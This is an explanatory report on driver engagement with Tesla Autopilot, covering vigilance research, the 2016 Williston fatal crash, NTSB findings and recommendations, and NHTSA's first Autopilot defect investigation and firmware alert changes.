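# Driver engagement in Tesla Autopilot: the NTSB crash investigations, the 2023 recall and its aftermath

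## What partial driving automation asks of the driver

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that Tesla released in October 2015. It steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over at once when the system fails. Since 2016, fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the driver did not react have led two US agencies to examine that requirement: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because of concerns about driver engagement, and people still disagree about whether the remedy worked.

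### Level 2 and the two parts of Autopilot

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both at once while the driver monitors the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. The scale was still unfinished when Tesla released Autopilot. SAE's first version, published in January 2014, gave detailed definitions for only the three highest levels, and the full set followed in September 2016, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

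The levels describe who does which job, so they are a poor measure of how well a car drives. A Level 2 system that drove a thousand miles without an error would still be Level 2, because the driver would still be responsible for watching it.

Autopilot's two main parts are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) and Autosteer. TACC holds the speed the driver sets, brakes to keep a chosen distance behind a slower vehicle, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, using the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. A driver can use TACC alone but can switch on Autosteer only once TACC is running. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its first Autopilot investigation, classed TACC alone as Level 1 and the two together as Level 2.

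Every partial driving automation system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its maker designed it. For Autopilot, the most important limit was crossing traffic. The NTSB found that Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably identify and respond to vehicles crossing the car's path. Limited-access roads have no such vehicles because they use ramps instead of junctions, and Tesla's manual accordingly reserved Autosteer for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Tesla described the domain to NHTSA slightly differently, as highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. But a divided highway can have junctions where a truck turns across the traffic, as one did near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in the first crash to test these limits.

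The software enforced some limits and left others to the driver. The NTSB calls the first kind hard constraints: the driver had to have a latched seat belt, TACC would hold no more than 45 mph where the system could not detect the speed limit, and the car issued warnings when it sensed no turning force from the driver's hands on the wheel. Road type was a soft constraint. Tesla stated it in the manual, but Autosteer would run on any road with adequate lane markings. The driver therefore had to supervise the car and also judge whether the road was suitable for Autopilot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, argued in 2016 that such systems should enforce their own operating domain "rather than relying on users to do so".

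### Four claims inside one assumption

The NTSB says a Level 2 driver must monitor the automation, stay aware of the traffic, understand the system's limits and be available to take over at any time. NHTSA similarly defines driver engagement as monitoring the driving environment and being ready to act immediately to avoid a collision. The design is safe only if drivers actually do these things, which depends on four conditions.

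1. **The driver knows the duty.** She understands that watching is her job, knows which roads and hazards the system cannot handle, and knows at each moment whether it is on.
2. **The driver keeps watching.** She does so for the whole trip, including on the hundredth trip after ninety-nine uneventful ones.
3. **The driver notices a failure.** Looking at the road is not sufficient here. She has to realise that the car is not going to brake for the thing in front of it.
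4. **The driver has time to act.** Enough seconds remain, after she has noticed, to brake or steer clear.

This report divides the assumption into four parts to sort the evidence, though neither agency divides it this way. A single crash can involve several of the parts. The report separates them because they need different fixes. For example, a clearer manual might help with the first but cannot help with the fourth.

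Tesla informed drivers through the manual, a user agreement they accepted before enabling Autosteer, and a message at every activation that read "Always keep your hands on the wheel". But NHTSA acknowledged that drivers do not always read manuals or obey them, and concluded that manufacturers "have a responsibility to design with the inattentive driver in mind". The NTSB cited 2016 research in which drivers did not fully understand what advanced automation could and could not do.

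The third claim is harder than it looks, because the most dangerous failure of a Level 2 system can give no outward sign. A car that has not detected an obstacle behaves just as it would on an empty road and sounds no alarm. The driver has to infer the failure from the absence of braking, and the longer she waits for the car to brake, the less time is left for the fourth claim. At 65 mph, a car covers about 95 feet every second.

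### Why watching is hard

Researchers have studied the second claim by far the longest. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched their screens, the more often they missed the blips, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, which he did in the laboratory.

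In Mackworth's "Clock Test", a simulated radar display, a pointer moved round a clock-like face in regular single steps, and participants had to report its occasional double steps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the usual rate as about 12 double steps per half-hour, in shifts that usually lasted two hours. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Later experiments on many other tasks confirmed this pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In most of these experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

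People watching for occasional signals miss many of them even at the start, and more as time passes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. Detection began at roughly 67, 72 and 85 percent. It ended near 75 percent on the best curve and a little above 50 percent on the other two.

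Mackworth also looked for remedies. A half-hour break, an interruption by telephone and telling people how well they were doing all helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This last result casts doubt on designs that rely on written warnings, since "Always drive attentively", a line from the Tesla manual, is a form of urging. A prompt that interrupts the driver during the trip seems more like the telephone call, but the clock experiments do not show whether a "hold the steering wheel" message has the same effect.

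After 75 years, researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. Since the 1960s, many have used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a missed signal: sensitivity (*d′*), the observer's ability to tell a signal from the background, and the response criterion (*β*), how sure the observer has to be before reporting one. If signals turn out to be rare, people may start to require stronger evidence and so detect fewer of them, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. Of two studies from 1963, one found a shift in criterion and the other a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility, also from 1963, is that people stop attending to the display for stretches of time, either by looking away or by thinking about something else while still looking at it. In the counts of hits and false alarms, these lapses can look like a mixture of the other two causes.

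A monitoring system could in principle detect a driver who looks away, but it is much harder to detect one who is watching the road but thinking about something else. A driver who sees the hazard but waits for stronger evidence before overriding the car is not inattentive in the ordinary sense.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to driving, since a road is more complex to watch than a clock, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports mixed findings on complicated displays. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people watching between 6 and 36 sources got little or no worse over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. Practice also matters. In one experiment, people who had trained on a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, maintained stable performance. Experienced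 drivers may detect brake lights in a similarly automatic way.

Other findings in the same review point the other way. People detect fewer signals when signals are rare and when they cannot predict the time or place. Mackworth's participants had about 24 signals an hour, whereas a driver on a good motorway may make many trips without Autopilot failing. People who first practise with frequent signals also do better later than people who start with infrequent ones, whatever rate they face afterwards. If that holds for cars, an owner whose first months with the system go smoothly is getting poor training for the day it fails. The laboratory percentages should not be applied directly to drivers, and direct observation of drivers using Autopilot is better evidence where it exists. But given the laboratory findings, it is unsafe to assume that willing and competent adults will keep watching because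 they were told to.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Mackworth's clock had no automation, so participants had to detect the signals themselves. People also check an automated system less carefully the longer it works well, an effect human-factors researchers call complacency. The NTSB cites Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), a study of this effect, and three later works to support its statement that "people are poor at monitoring automation".

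Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts from the premise that designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator then gets the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average. The operator also needs to understand what is going on. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but somebody who has to step in suddenly can act only on minimal information.

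Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's research to say that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. (This goes further than the clock data, in which people detected fewer signals but still detected most of them.) She concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, but operators will not notice that the alarm is broken if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same objection applies to Tesla's measurement of force on the steering wheel. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at something else, which is why the NTSB judged wheel torque a poor stand-in for engagement.

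Bainbridge's advice on fast failures applies most directly to cars. She held that a process that can go wrong within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car on a highway can fail within seconds, yet it relies on the driver as its backup.

Parts of the argument are weaker for cars than for industrial plants. Most Autopilot users still drive by hand on other roads, so their skills are less likely to fade, and a driver can brake without first working out why the system failed. But time is a bigger problem in cars, because a driver at highway speed does not have the several minutes that a plant operator may have to find out what is happening.

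### Who checks the assumption

In the United States, nobody outside the manufacturer had to confirm any of the four claims before Autopilot went on sale. Under a 1966 law, NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. In Europe, by contrast, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Many features of a car fall under no US standard, and manufacturers test new technology themselves and decide when it is ready. No federal standard governed how a Level 2 system should keep its driver engaged, so Tesla could fully certify a car without addressing how Autopilot did this.

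Safety standards sometimes follow new technology, but slowly. Manufacturers developed electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, in the late 1980s and began to fit it in the 1990s. NHTSA required it on all new light vehicles from September 2011. In September 2016, the agency issued voluntary guidance on automation. The guidance dealt mainly with Levels 3 to 5 and, the NTSB noted, contained no performance guidance specifically for Level 2.

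NHTSA's main powers apply after a car is sold. It can open a defect investigation, demand information from the manufacturer, and compel a recall if it finds a defect that affects safety. A manufacturer cannot always avoid a recall by showing that the driver ignored the instructions. NHTSA cites a 1975 appeals court ruling against General Motors, under which an unreasonable risk from misuse by owners may count as a safety defect if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Much of the later argument about Autopilot depends on this standard, since few kinds of misuse are easier to foresee than a driver who stops watching a car that seems to drive itself. NHTSA can also close an investigation without ruling out a defect, and reopen the matter later.

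The NTSB is an independent agency, founded in 1967, that establishes the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It cannot order a recall or redesign, and manufacturers and regulators can decline its recommendations.

The attentive driver was therefore an assumption in Tesla's design and an instruction in Tesla's manual. No government certificate stood behind it.

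## The Williston crash, 2016

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit the side of a truck's trailer on US Highway 27A, about five miles west of Williston, Florida. The truck had come from the opposite direction and was turning left across the car's lanes into a side road. The car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. It went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. It then carried on for about 910 feet, through a culvert and two wire fences, before it broke a utility pole and came to rest in a front yard. The driver, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

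Neither Brown nor Autopilot braked or steered away. The Model S also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both switched on, but neither activated, so the car gave Brown no warning of any kind. According to the NTSB, Tesla had designed these systems to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected an object it could not classify as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected the object too. The recorded data contain no sign that the car detected the trailer as either a moving or a stationary hazard.

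### The last 41 minutes

Brown had bought the car new in August 2015. It received Autosteer through a software update that October and firmware 7.1, the version running at the time of the crash, in April 2016, according to *Special Crash Investigations Program*, a presentation by NHTSA crash investigator Herrera (2018). Brown had therefore had access to Autosteer for about seven months when he crashed.

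On the day of the crash, he finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off at 3:55 p.m. for the next one, in North Carolina. He first took State Road 24, a two-lane road with no centre divider, then turned onto US-27A in Bronson. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The table shows the last part of the trip, as the NTSB and NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reconstructed it.

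| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.2 min | Brown switches on Autosteer, 6.7 miles from the crash site, on an undivided stretch of US-27A |
| About 5 min | The divided highway begins, and he sets the cruise speed to 65 mph |
| 1 min 51 s | Having raised the speed in steps, he sets it to 74 mph, his last recorded input |
| 1 min 35 s | From here on, TACC detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 s | The car and the truck come within sight of each other |
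| 0 s | Impact at 74 mph |

The 10.4 seconds is an upper estimate. The road comes over a crest west of the junction and slopes down towards it. The NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet, which a car at 74 mph covers in 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's figures are mostly lower. In its 2017 closing report, NHTSA estimated that the truck was in view for at least seven seconds. Herrera describes a test at the site with similar vehicles. The approaching driver began to see the top of the truck at 1,417 feet, about 13 seconds away at 74 mph, and could see all of it at 961 feet, about 9 seconds away.

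The useful time was probably shorter than the longer sight-line figures suggest, because a truck waiting in the median is not yet an emergency. A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. The truck driver first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the car. In a second interview, he said he had noticed it at the crest as he pulled away and had thought he had time to finish the turn.

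Even so, an alert driver could probably have stopped. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking on dry asphalt (0.7 g), a car at 74 mph needs about 425 feet to stop, a distance it covers in roughly four seconds at that speed. The NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash. Enough time to act is the last of the four conditions that a Level 2 design depends on, and it was present at Williston.

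### The alert sequence in firmware 7.1

Autopilot estimated Brown's engagement mainly from steering-wheel torque, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. Use of the turn signal or the cruise-control stalk also counted as a sign of engagement, according to NHTSA. When Autopilot detected no such sign, it went through a fixed sequence, which the two agencies describe as follows:

1. Above 45 mph, Autopilot waited between one and five minutes.
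2. The instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel".
3. After 15 seconds without a response, a chime sounded.
4. After another 10 seconds, a louder chime sounded.
5. A last message told the driver to put his hands on the wheel to maintain speed. Five seconds after the louder alert stage began, Autopilot started to slow the car. If he still did nothing, it brought the car to a full stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.

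The wait in step 1 was longer behind another vehicle than on a clear road. At 45 mph or below, the car gave no hands-off warning unless it took a sharp enough curve. The NTSB says the type of road had no effect on the timing in firmware 7.1, but NHTSA lists road class among the factors. NHTSA may have been describing the firmware Tesla released in September 2016, which did take road type into account.

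A touch on the wheel at any point cancelled the warnings, and the driver could restart the sequence in this way as often as he liked. With the longest wait, a driver at 74 mph could cover nearly seven miles without touching the wheel before the car began to slow. A driver who touched it for a second or two at each prompt would never reach that stage, however long the trip. (The September firmware shortened the wait and added a lockout after repeated warnings.)

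The final step, stopping the car if the driver had not responded, could create another danger. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote in a concurring statement that a car stopped in the travel lane of a fast road is likely to cause a serious collision. The agency had investigated many crashes into slow or stopped traffic near roadworks. Most of them happened despite a mile or two of conspicuous signs, and a Tesla that stopped this way would have no signs leading up to it.

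### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

During the 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1.1 percent of the time. It displayed the first visual alert seven times and went on to the first chime six times, but never reached the louder chime. The longest interval without detected contact was nearly six minutes, slightly more than the five-minute maximum wait before a warning. Time spent at or below 45 mph, when no warning was due on a straight road, might explain the difference.

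Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a trade-press summary of the investigators' data, reports that the log recorded hands on the wheel for only one to three seconds after each of the six chimes. So on six occasions out of seven, Brown did not respond to the written message within 15 seconds, but he did respond to the sound. He may not have been looking at the instrument panel, or he may have learned over seven months that he did not need to respond to the message right away. The torque data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

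The Express Tribune (2017) reported that Brown kept his hands off the wheel for long periods despite repeated automated warnings. He did, but he also responded to each warning before the second chime, which was all the firmware required. The seventh warning carried no heavier consequence than the first. The software let him keep his hands off the wheel for about 99 percent of the time, although the car's manual required him to keep them on it at all times.

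For comparison, the NTSB cited a new United Nations Economic Commission for Europe rule on lane-keeping systems, which it expected to take effect in early 2018. Under that rule, a car must give a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and switch the system off in a controlled way after one minute. Brown's longest interval was more than twenty times the 15-second limit. If he had still touched the wheel for only a couple of seconds at each prompt, the UN timing would have given him between 70 and 130 warnings in 37 minutes, depending on how long he let each one run. Few people would put up with that for long, and they might either keep a hand on the wheel or stop using the system.

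### What the manual said and what the car enforced

Tesla's written instructions were much stricter than the limits in its software. The difference is clearest for the three rules that mattered most at Williston.

| | Instruction in the owner's manual | Limit in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Highways with access only by entry and exit ramps | None on road type; Autosteer worked wherever the car detected lane markings |
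| Hands | On the wheel at all times | Brief contact at each prompt |
| Attention | A "fully attentive driver" | None beyond the signs of engagement described above |

The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions. Hart doubted that they had much effect. He wrote that very few owners read the manual and that people who borrow the car are even less likely to. An owner who does read it may forget it, or may be impressed enough by the car to test its limits. He also thought the passage allowing Autosteer on "highways" was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway.

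The car already had the information needed to restrict Autopilot to certain types of road, but Tesla used road type to limit Autopilot's speed, not to decide whether it could run. The car worked out the road type and speed limit from its GPS position, map data and camera readings of speed signs. On State Road 24, which had no centre divider and was classified as "non-preferred", the software capped Autopilot at 5 mph above the speed limit. On US-27A, a "preferred" road, it allowed up to 90 mph.

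The NTSB saw the central problem with the design as allowing Autopilot to be used on roads with crossing traffic, even though the car had the means to prevent it. The agency concluded that if a system does not restrict itself to the conditions it was designed for, "the risk of driver misuse remains". The 2016 federal guidance had largely left out Level 2 systems, but the NTSB argued that the operational design domain was just as important for them because they have more limitations.

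Enforcing Autopilot's operating domain would have prevented Brown from using it on US-27A only if the domain had been defined strictly enough. Tesla classified the highway as "preferred" even though it had junctions, businesses and private driveways along it. Blocking Autopilot on non-preferred roads would therefore have disabled it on State Road 24 but not where Brown died. Blocking it on every road without entry and exit ramps, in line with the stricter passage in the manual, would have disabled it on both.

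### Why Brown did not react

The NTSB concluded that Brown was not paying attention to driving but could not establish why. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs, and no mechanical fault. Nothing blocked his view, and the sun was high and behind him. His phone records showed no call or text message near the time of the crash. Investigators found no evidence that he was using any of his other devices, but their examinations of the phone and one of two laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged.

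Some news reports claimed that he had been watching a film. NHTSA's crash investigators found a laptop and a compatible adjustable mount at the front passenger seat, which would have let him use a computer from the driver's seat. They found no portable DVD player, discs or other evidence of films, and left the question open. Herrera adds that the mount's attachments were all loose, so nobody could determine their position before the crash.

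It is also unclear whether Brown understood the system's limits. The NTSB inferred that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, because he habitually used Autopilot on unsuitable roads and went long periods without touching the wheel. A clearer explanation might help a driver who does not know that the car cannot detect crossing trucks, but it would do little for one who knows and has stopped worrying because nothing has gone wrong. The agency cited both "overreliance" and "a lack of understanding" in its findings, but the evidence from one trip cannot show how much each contributed.

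### The argument against torque

In 2017, many manufacturers used steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers. The NTSB names models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo alongside Tesla's. The agency called this common method a "poor surrogate means" of determining how engaged a driver is, because driving is mainly a visual task and someone can touch the wheel without looking up.

The NTSB separately concluded that the way Autopilot monitored and responded to the driver's contact with the wheel was not an effective method of ensuring engagement. This conclusion covers both the sensor and the timing of the system's response. Even a perfect sensor would achieve little if the car waited five minutes before using its output, and a 15-second timer would achieve less than it appears to if the driver could satisfy it with one hand on the wheel while reading.

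If torque is a poor measure of attention, then the 25 seconds of detected contact in the Williston data are also weak evidence of inattention. A driver can watch the road closely with his hands in his lap, and the log would look the same. Brown did nothing when a 53-foot trailer crossed in front of him in clear daylight, which shows that he was not watching, at least at the end. The low contact figure is much better evidence of how little Autopilot required from a driver to keep running.

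As an alternative, the NTSB pointed to cameras that follow the driver's eyes or head and so come closer to measuring attention. Researchers had long used eye-tracking in driving simulators, Toyota had fitted it to some Lexus cars, and Cadillac was introducing an infrared camera on the steering column of its 2018 CT6 to track the driver's head position.

### How the NTSB divided the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with Brown's failure to react to the truck because of "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's operational design contributed to this overreliance by permitting Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against.

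The truck driver had a legal duty to give way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, at 3.1 nanograms per millilitre. The NTSB could not tell from this whether he was impaired, and officers at the scene saw no signs of it.

The NTSB treated the design as a less direct cause than the two drivers' actions, because it contributed to the overreliance that led to the inattention. The statement does not mention Autopilot's failure to detect the truck. Tesla had not designed the system to detect crossing traffic, so in the agency's account nothing had malfunctioned. NHTSA also investigated the crash and closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The two conclusions are compatible, because a system can perform as designed while the design encourages people to stop watching the road.

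The NTSB said that it could not determine the reason for Brown's inattention, yet it attributed that inattention to overreliance. It probably meant that overreliance explained why he felt able to stop watching the road, but that it did not know what he was doing instead. Even so, overreliance is an inference from his pattern of use. Drivers without any automation also fail to notice trucks, and one crash is not enough to establish what Brown would have done in an ordinary car.

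Tesla said in 2016 that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility", The Express Tribune reported when the NTSB released its evidence. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, placed more emphasis on the system's design. In a statement carried by the trade magazine ISHN, he said that safeguards that should have kept Brown from using the system on certain roads "were lacking". He also joined Hart's concurring statement, which described the crash as an example of automation introduced "because we can", without enough thought about the people using it. Hart added that the name "Autopilot" might mislead the public, because car buyers may conclude that the system does everything, while airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on.

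### The seven recommendations

The NTSB adopted its report on 12 September 2017 and issued seven new recommendations.

| Number | Addressed to | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | US Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand the role of automated control systems in a crash |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 cars have safeguards limiting the automation to the conditions it was designed for |
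| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the data definitions from H-17-37 as a benchmark for new cars with automated control, and make the data readily available to investigators and regulators |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on |
| H-17-41 | Six manufacturers of Level 2 cars | Build in those safeguards |
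| H-17-42 | The same six manufacturers | Sense driver engagement more effectively, and alert the driver when it is lacking |
| H-17-43 | Two industry associations | Tell their members why such safeguards matter |

The three recommendations on data came from the investigators' difficulties. The Model S had no event data recorder of the kind federal rules describe, and no rule required one. Investigators recovered the car's memory card but had to rely on Tesla to decode it. Tesla supplied 53 variables; according to Electronic Design, the car could record hundreds. The data were valuable in disproving, for example, a motorist's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her about a mile before the crash while she was driving at 85 mph. However, nobody outside Tesla could independently check the data.

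The car also saved no pictures of the truck, because it stored camera images only when its collision warning or emergency braking activated, and neither did. The eight images on the card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Recommendation H-17-40 addressed a broader gap in the data. Crash counts cannot show whether Autopilot is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving without a record of how many miles people drive with it on.

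In recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42, the NTSB asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo for changes to the cars themselves. Tesla's response later became the subject of a separate dispute.

Under H-17-41, manufacturers would "incorporate system safeguards" so that drivers could use the automation only in the conditions for which it was designed. This approach has the advantage of not depending on knowledge of what a driver is thinking or where he is looking. If Autosteer had been unavailable on roads with junctions, Brown would have had to steer for himself on US-27A, which would have given him a strong reason to watch the road. The approach is weakened, however, by letting each manufacturer define its own conditions. The domain Tesla had described to NHTSA required a centre divider but not ramps, so it would have included US-27A at the crash site. A company could therefore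 satisfy the wording by enforcing a broad domain and still leave its drivers exposed to crossing trucks. H-17-38 would have given NHTSA a way to verify the safeguards, but it did not call for the agency to decide how broad the domain should be.

Recommendation H-17-42 applied to every road, including those for which Autopilot was suitable. In it, the NTSB asked manufacturers to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert the driver when it was lacking. The NTSB did not prescribe a camera, a maximum interval or a penalty for ignoring the alerts, which gave engineers freedom but made compliance hard to judge. Investigators could not establish where Brown was looking, so it is unclear whether such a system would have saved him. A camera trained on his eyes could have detected that he was looking at a laptop and sounded an alarm within seconds, but if he was facing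 the road and thinking about his next job, it might have classified him as attentive until the impact.

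## NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, 2016–2017

NHTSA finished investigating the Williston crash eight months before the NTSB adopted those seven recommendations. Its defect investigation, PE16-007, ran from 28 June 2016 to 19 January 2017 and covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from model years 2014 to 2016. In its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), NHTSA wrote that it had identified no defect in Autopilot or automatic emergency braking.

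"PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA saw no need to go further. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The report's count of failures lists zero crashes and zero deaths, although a death had prompted the investigation. This is probably because NHTSA found no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed.

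### The case for closing it

NHTSA had good evidence that cars of the period could not brake automatically for a crossing truck. Between 2007 and 2011, a project it sponsored tested automatic braking in several types of crash. When the target vehicle crossed the car's path, the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. During PE16-007, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers whether this had changed. None had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. NHTSA also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle in a crossing path.

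This result occurred because the Tesla's camera software classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, and its radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer met neither criterion. The criteria were narrow because braking hard for a harmless object is also dangerous.

NHTSA then subpoenaed Tesla's logs and images for other crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds after it disengaged. A little over half of these crashes happened on highways, typically when another car cut in or when the car ahead changed lanes and revealed slower traffic. Others happened in places unsuited to Autopilot, such as city streets, ramps and roadworks. Most of the crashes developed in less than three or four seconds.

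NHTSA compared these times with a General Motors study of how long drivers look away from the road. With adaptive cruise control, with or without lane centring, most glances lasted three seconds or less. Many of the crashes therefore took no longer than an ordinary glance, and no hands-off timer could have prevented them. NHTSA estimated that Brown, however, was distracted for at least seven seconds, and called such lapses "uncommon, but foreseeable".

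The timing supports Tesla's case that the alerts were not defective, but it is a problem for the Level 2 design. If most failures leave about three seconds, a driver who is the only backup can hardly look away. NHTSA responded that attentive drivers gain time by anticipating what other drivers will do. But according to a footnote on the same General Motors study, drivers may take long glances slightly more often when lane centring works perfectly than when it is imperfect. If so, improving the steering may reduce the attention that the design depends on.

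NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a formal demand for information, to find out what kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. According to NHTSA, the engineers had tested and validated solutions and built them into the released product. The agency concluded that Tesla's work "appears" to have addressed any unreasonable risk from such misuse.

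### The foreseeable-misuse test

NHTSA asked about misuse because of a 1975 D.C. Circuit ruling against General Motors, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, which lawyers call "Wheels". The government had sued GM for failing to notify buyers of certain 1960–65 pickup trucks that the wheels were defective. The case was the first appeal over the duty to notify owners under the 1966 safety law.

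Under the court's test, a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and a court judges the number in light of the failure rate of comparable parts, the importance of the part and the severity of the harm. Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse" by owners, meaning abuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Once the government has shown enough failures, the burden shifts to the manufacturer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that the manufacturer can still argue that unforeseeable abuse by owners caused the failures. The appeals court sent the 1975 case back so that GM could try to prove such abuse, but GM settled and recalled the wheels.

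To compel a recall, NHTSA must also show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. This part of the test concerns the future crashes and injuries that the defect is likely to cause.

The test is harder to apply to Autopilot than to a wheel. A wheel that breaks has plainly failed, no matter who overloaded it. In the Williston crash, Autopilot worked as designed, but the driver stopped paying attention. There was no failure if only the machine's performance counts, but each crash of this kind is arguably a failure of the design if the design depends on drivers paying attention and they foreseeably stop.

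NHTSA had already leaned towards the second reading. On 23 September, while PE16-007 was open, NHTSA (2016) set out its view of the law in an enforcement bulletin. The bulletin has no legal force, but in it the agency counted design flaws as defects and wrote that a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road when engineers know the cause of a hazard. Its examples of a possible unreasonable risk included a semi-autonomous system that does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who has to retake control.

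When NHTSA closed PE16-007, it cited the 1975 ruling and, in a footnote on designing for inattentive drivers, the bulletin. It had also called a long distraction foreseeable. Tesla therefore could not rely on the manual alone, and the outcome depended on whether its safeguards were good enough. NHTSA's published reasoning on that question is thin. The agency described the alerts and their recent revision, but it gave no measure of how well they kept drivers watching and no standard for how well they should. Its comparison with other manufacturers does not help, because it concerned braking. Comparable cars are relevant under the 1975 test, but the fact that no manufacturer's brakes could handle crossing traffic is, if anything, a reason to monitor the driver more closely.

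### Firmware 8 and the first strikeout

Tesla sent firmware 8 to its whole fleet on 23 September 2016, the day the bulletin appeared, as an ordinary over-the-air update without a recall. The table compares how long a driver could go without touching the wheel before the first visual alert. The firmware 8 times are those the NTSB gives for "preferred" roads.

| Speed | Firmware 7.1 | Firmware 8 |
|---|---|---|
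| Below 8 mph | No alert on a straight road | No alert |
| 8–45 mph | No alert on a straight road | 10 minutes |
| Above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes, longer behind another vehicle | 3 minutes behind another vehicle, 2 minutes otherwise |

The longest wait before a warning at highway speed fell from five minutes to three, though the shortest in firmware 7.1 had been one minute. Even the two-minute wait was eight times the 15 seconds in the United Nations rule. At 74 mph, a car covers about two and a half miles in two minutes.

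The larger change was the strikeout, which made Autosteer unavailable after repeated warnings, but the official accounts differ on the details. In the main text of its report, the NTSB wrote that three alerts made Autosteer unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. In an appendix, it wrote that any three warnings in one trip disabled Autopilot for the rest of that trip, as did a single failure to respond before the car began to slow. NHTSA described the penalty as applying to drivers who did not respond adequately. A driver who promptly touches the wheel at every message would be locked out after the third if each message counts, but might never be locked out if only ignored messages do.

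Brown let six of his seven visual alerts continue until the chime sounded. Had he driven the same way under firmware 8, he would probably have lost Autosteer under either account of the strikeout rule and been steering manually on US-27A.

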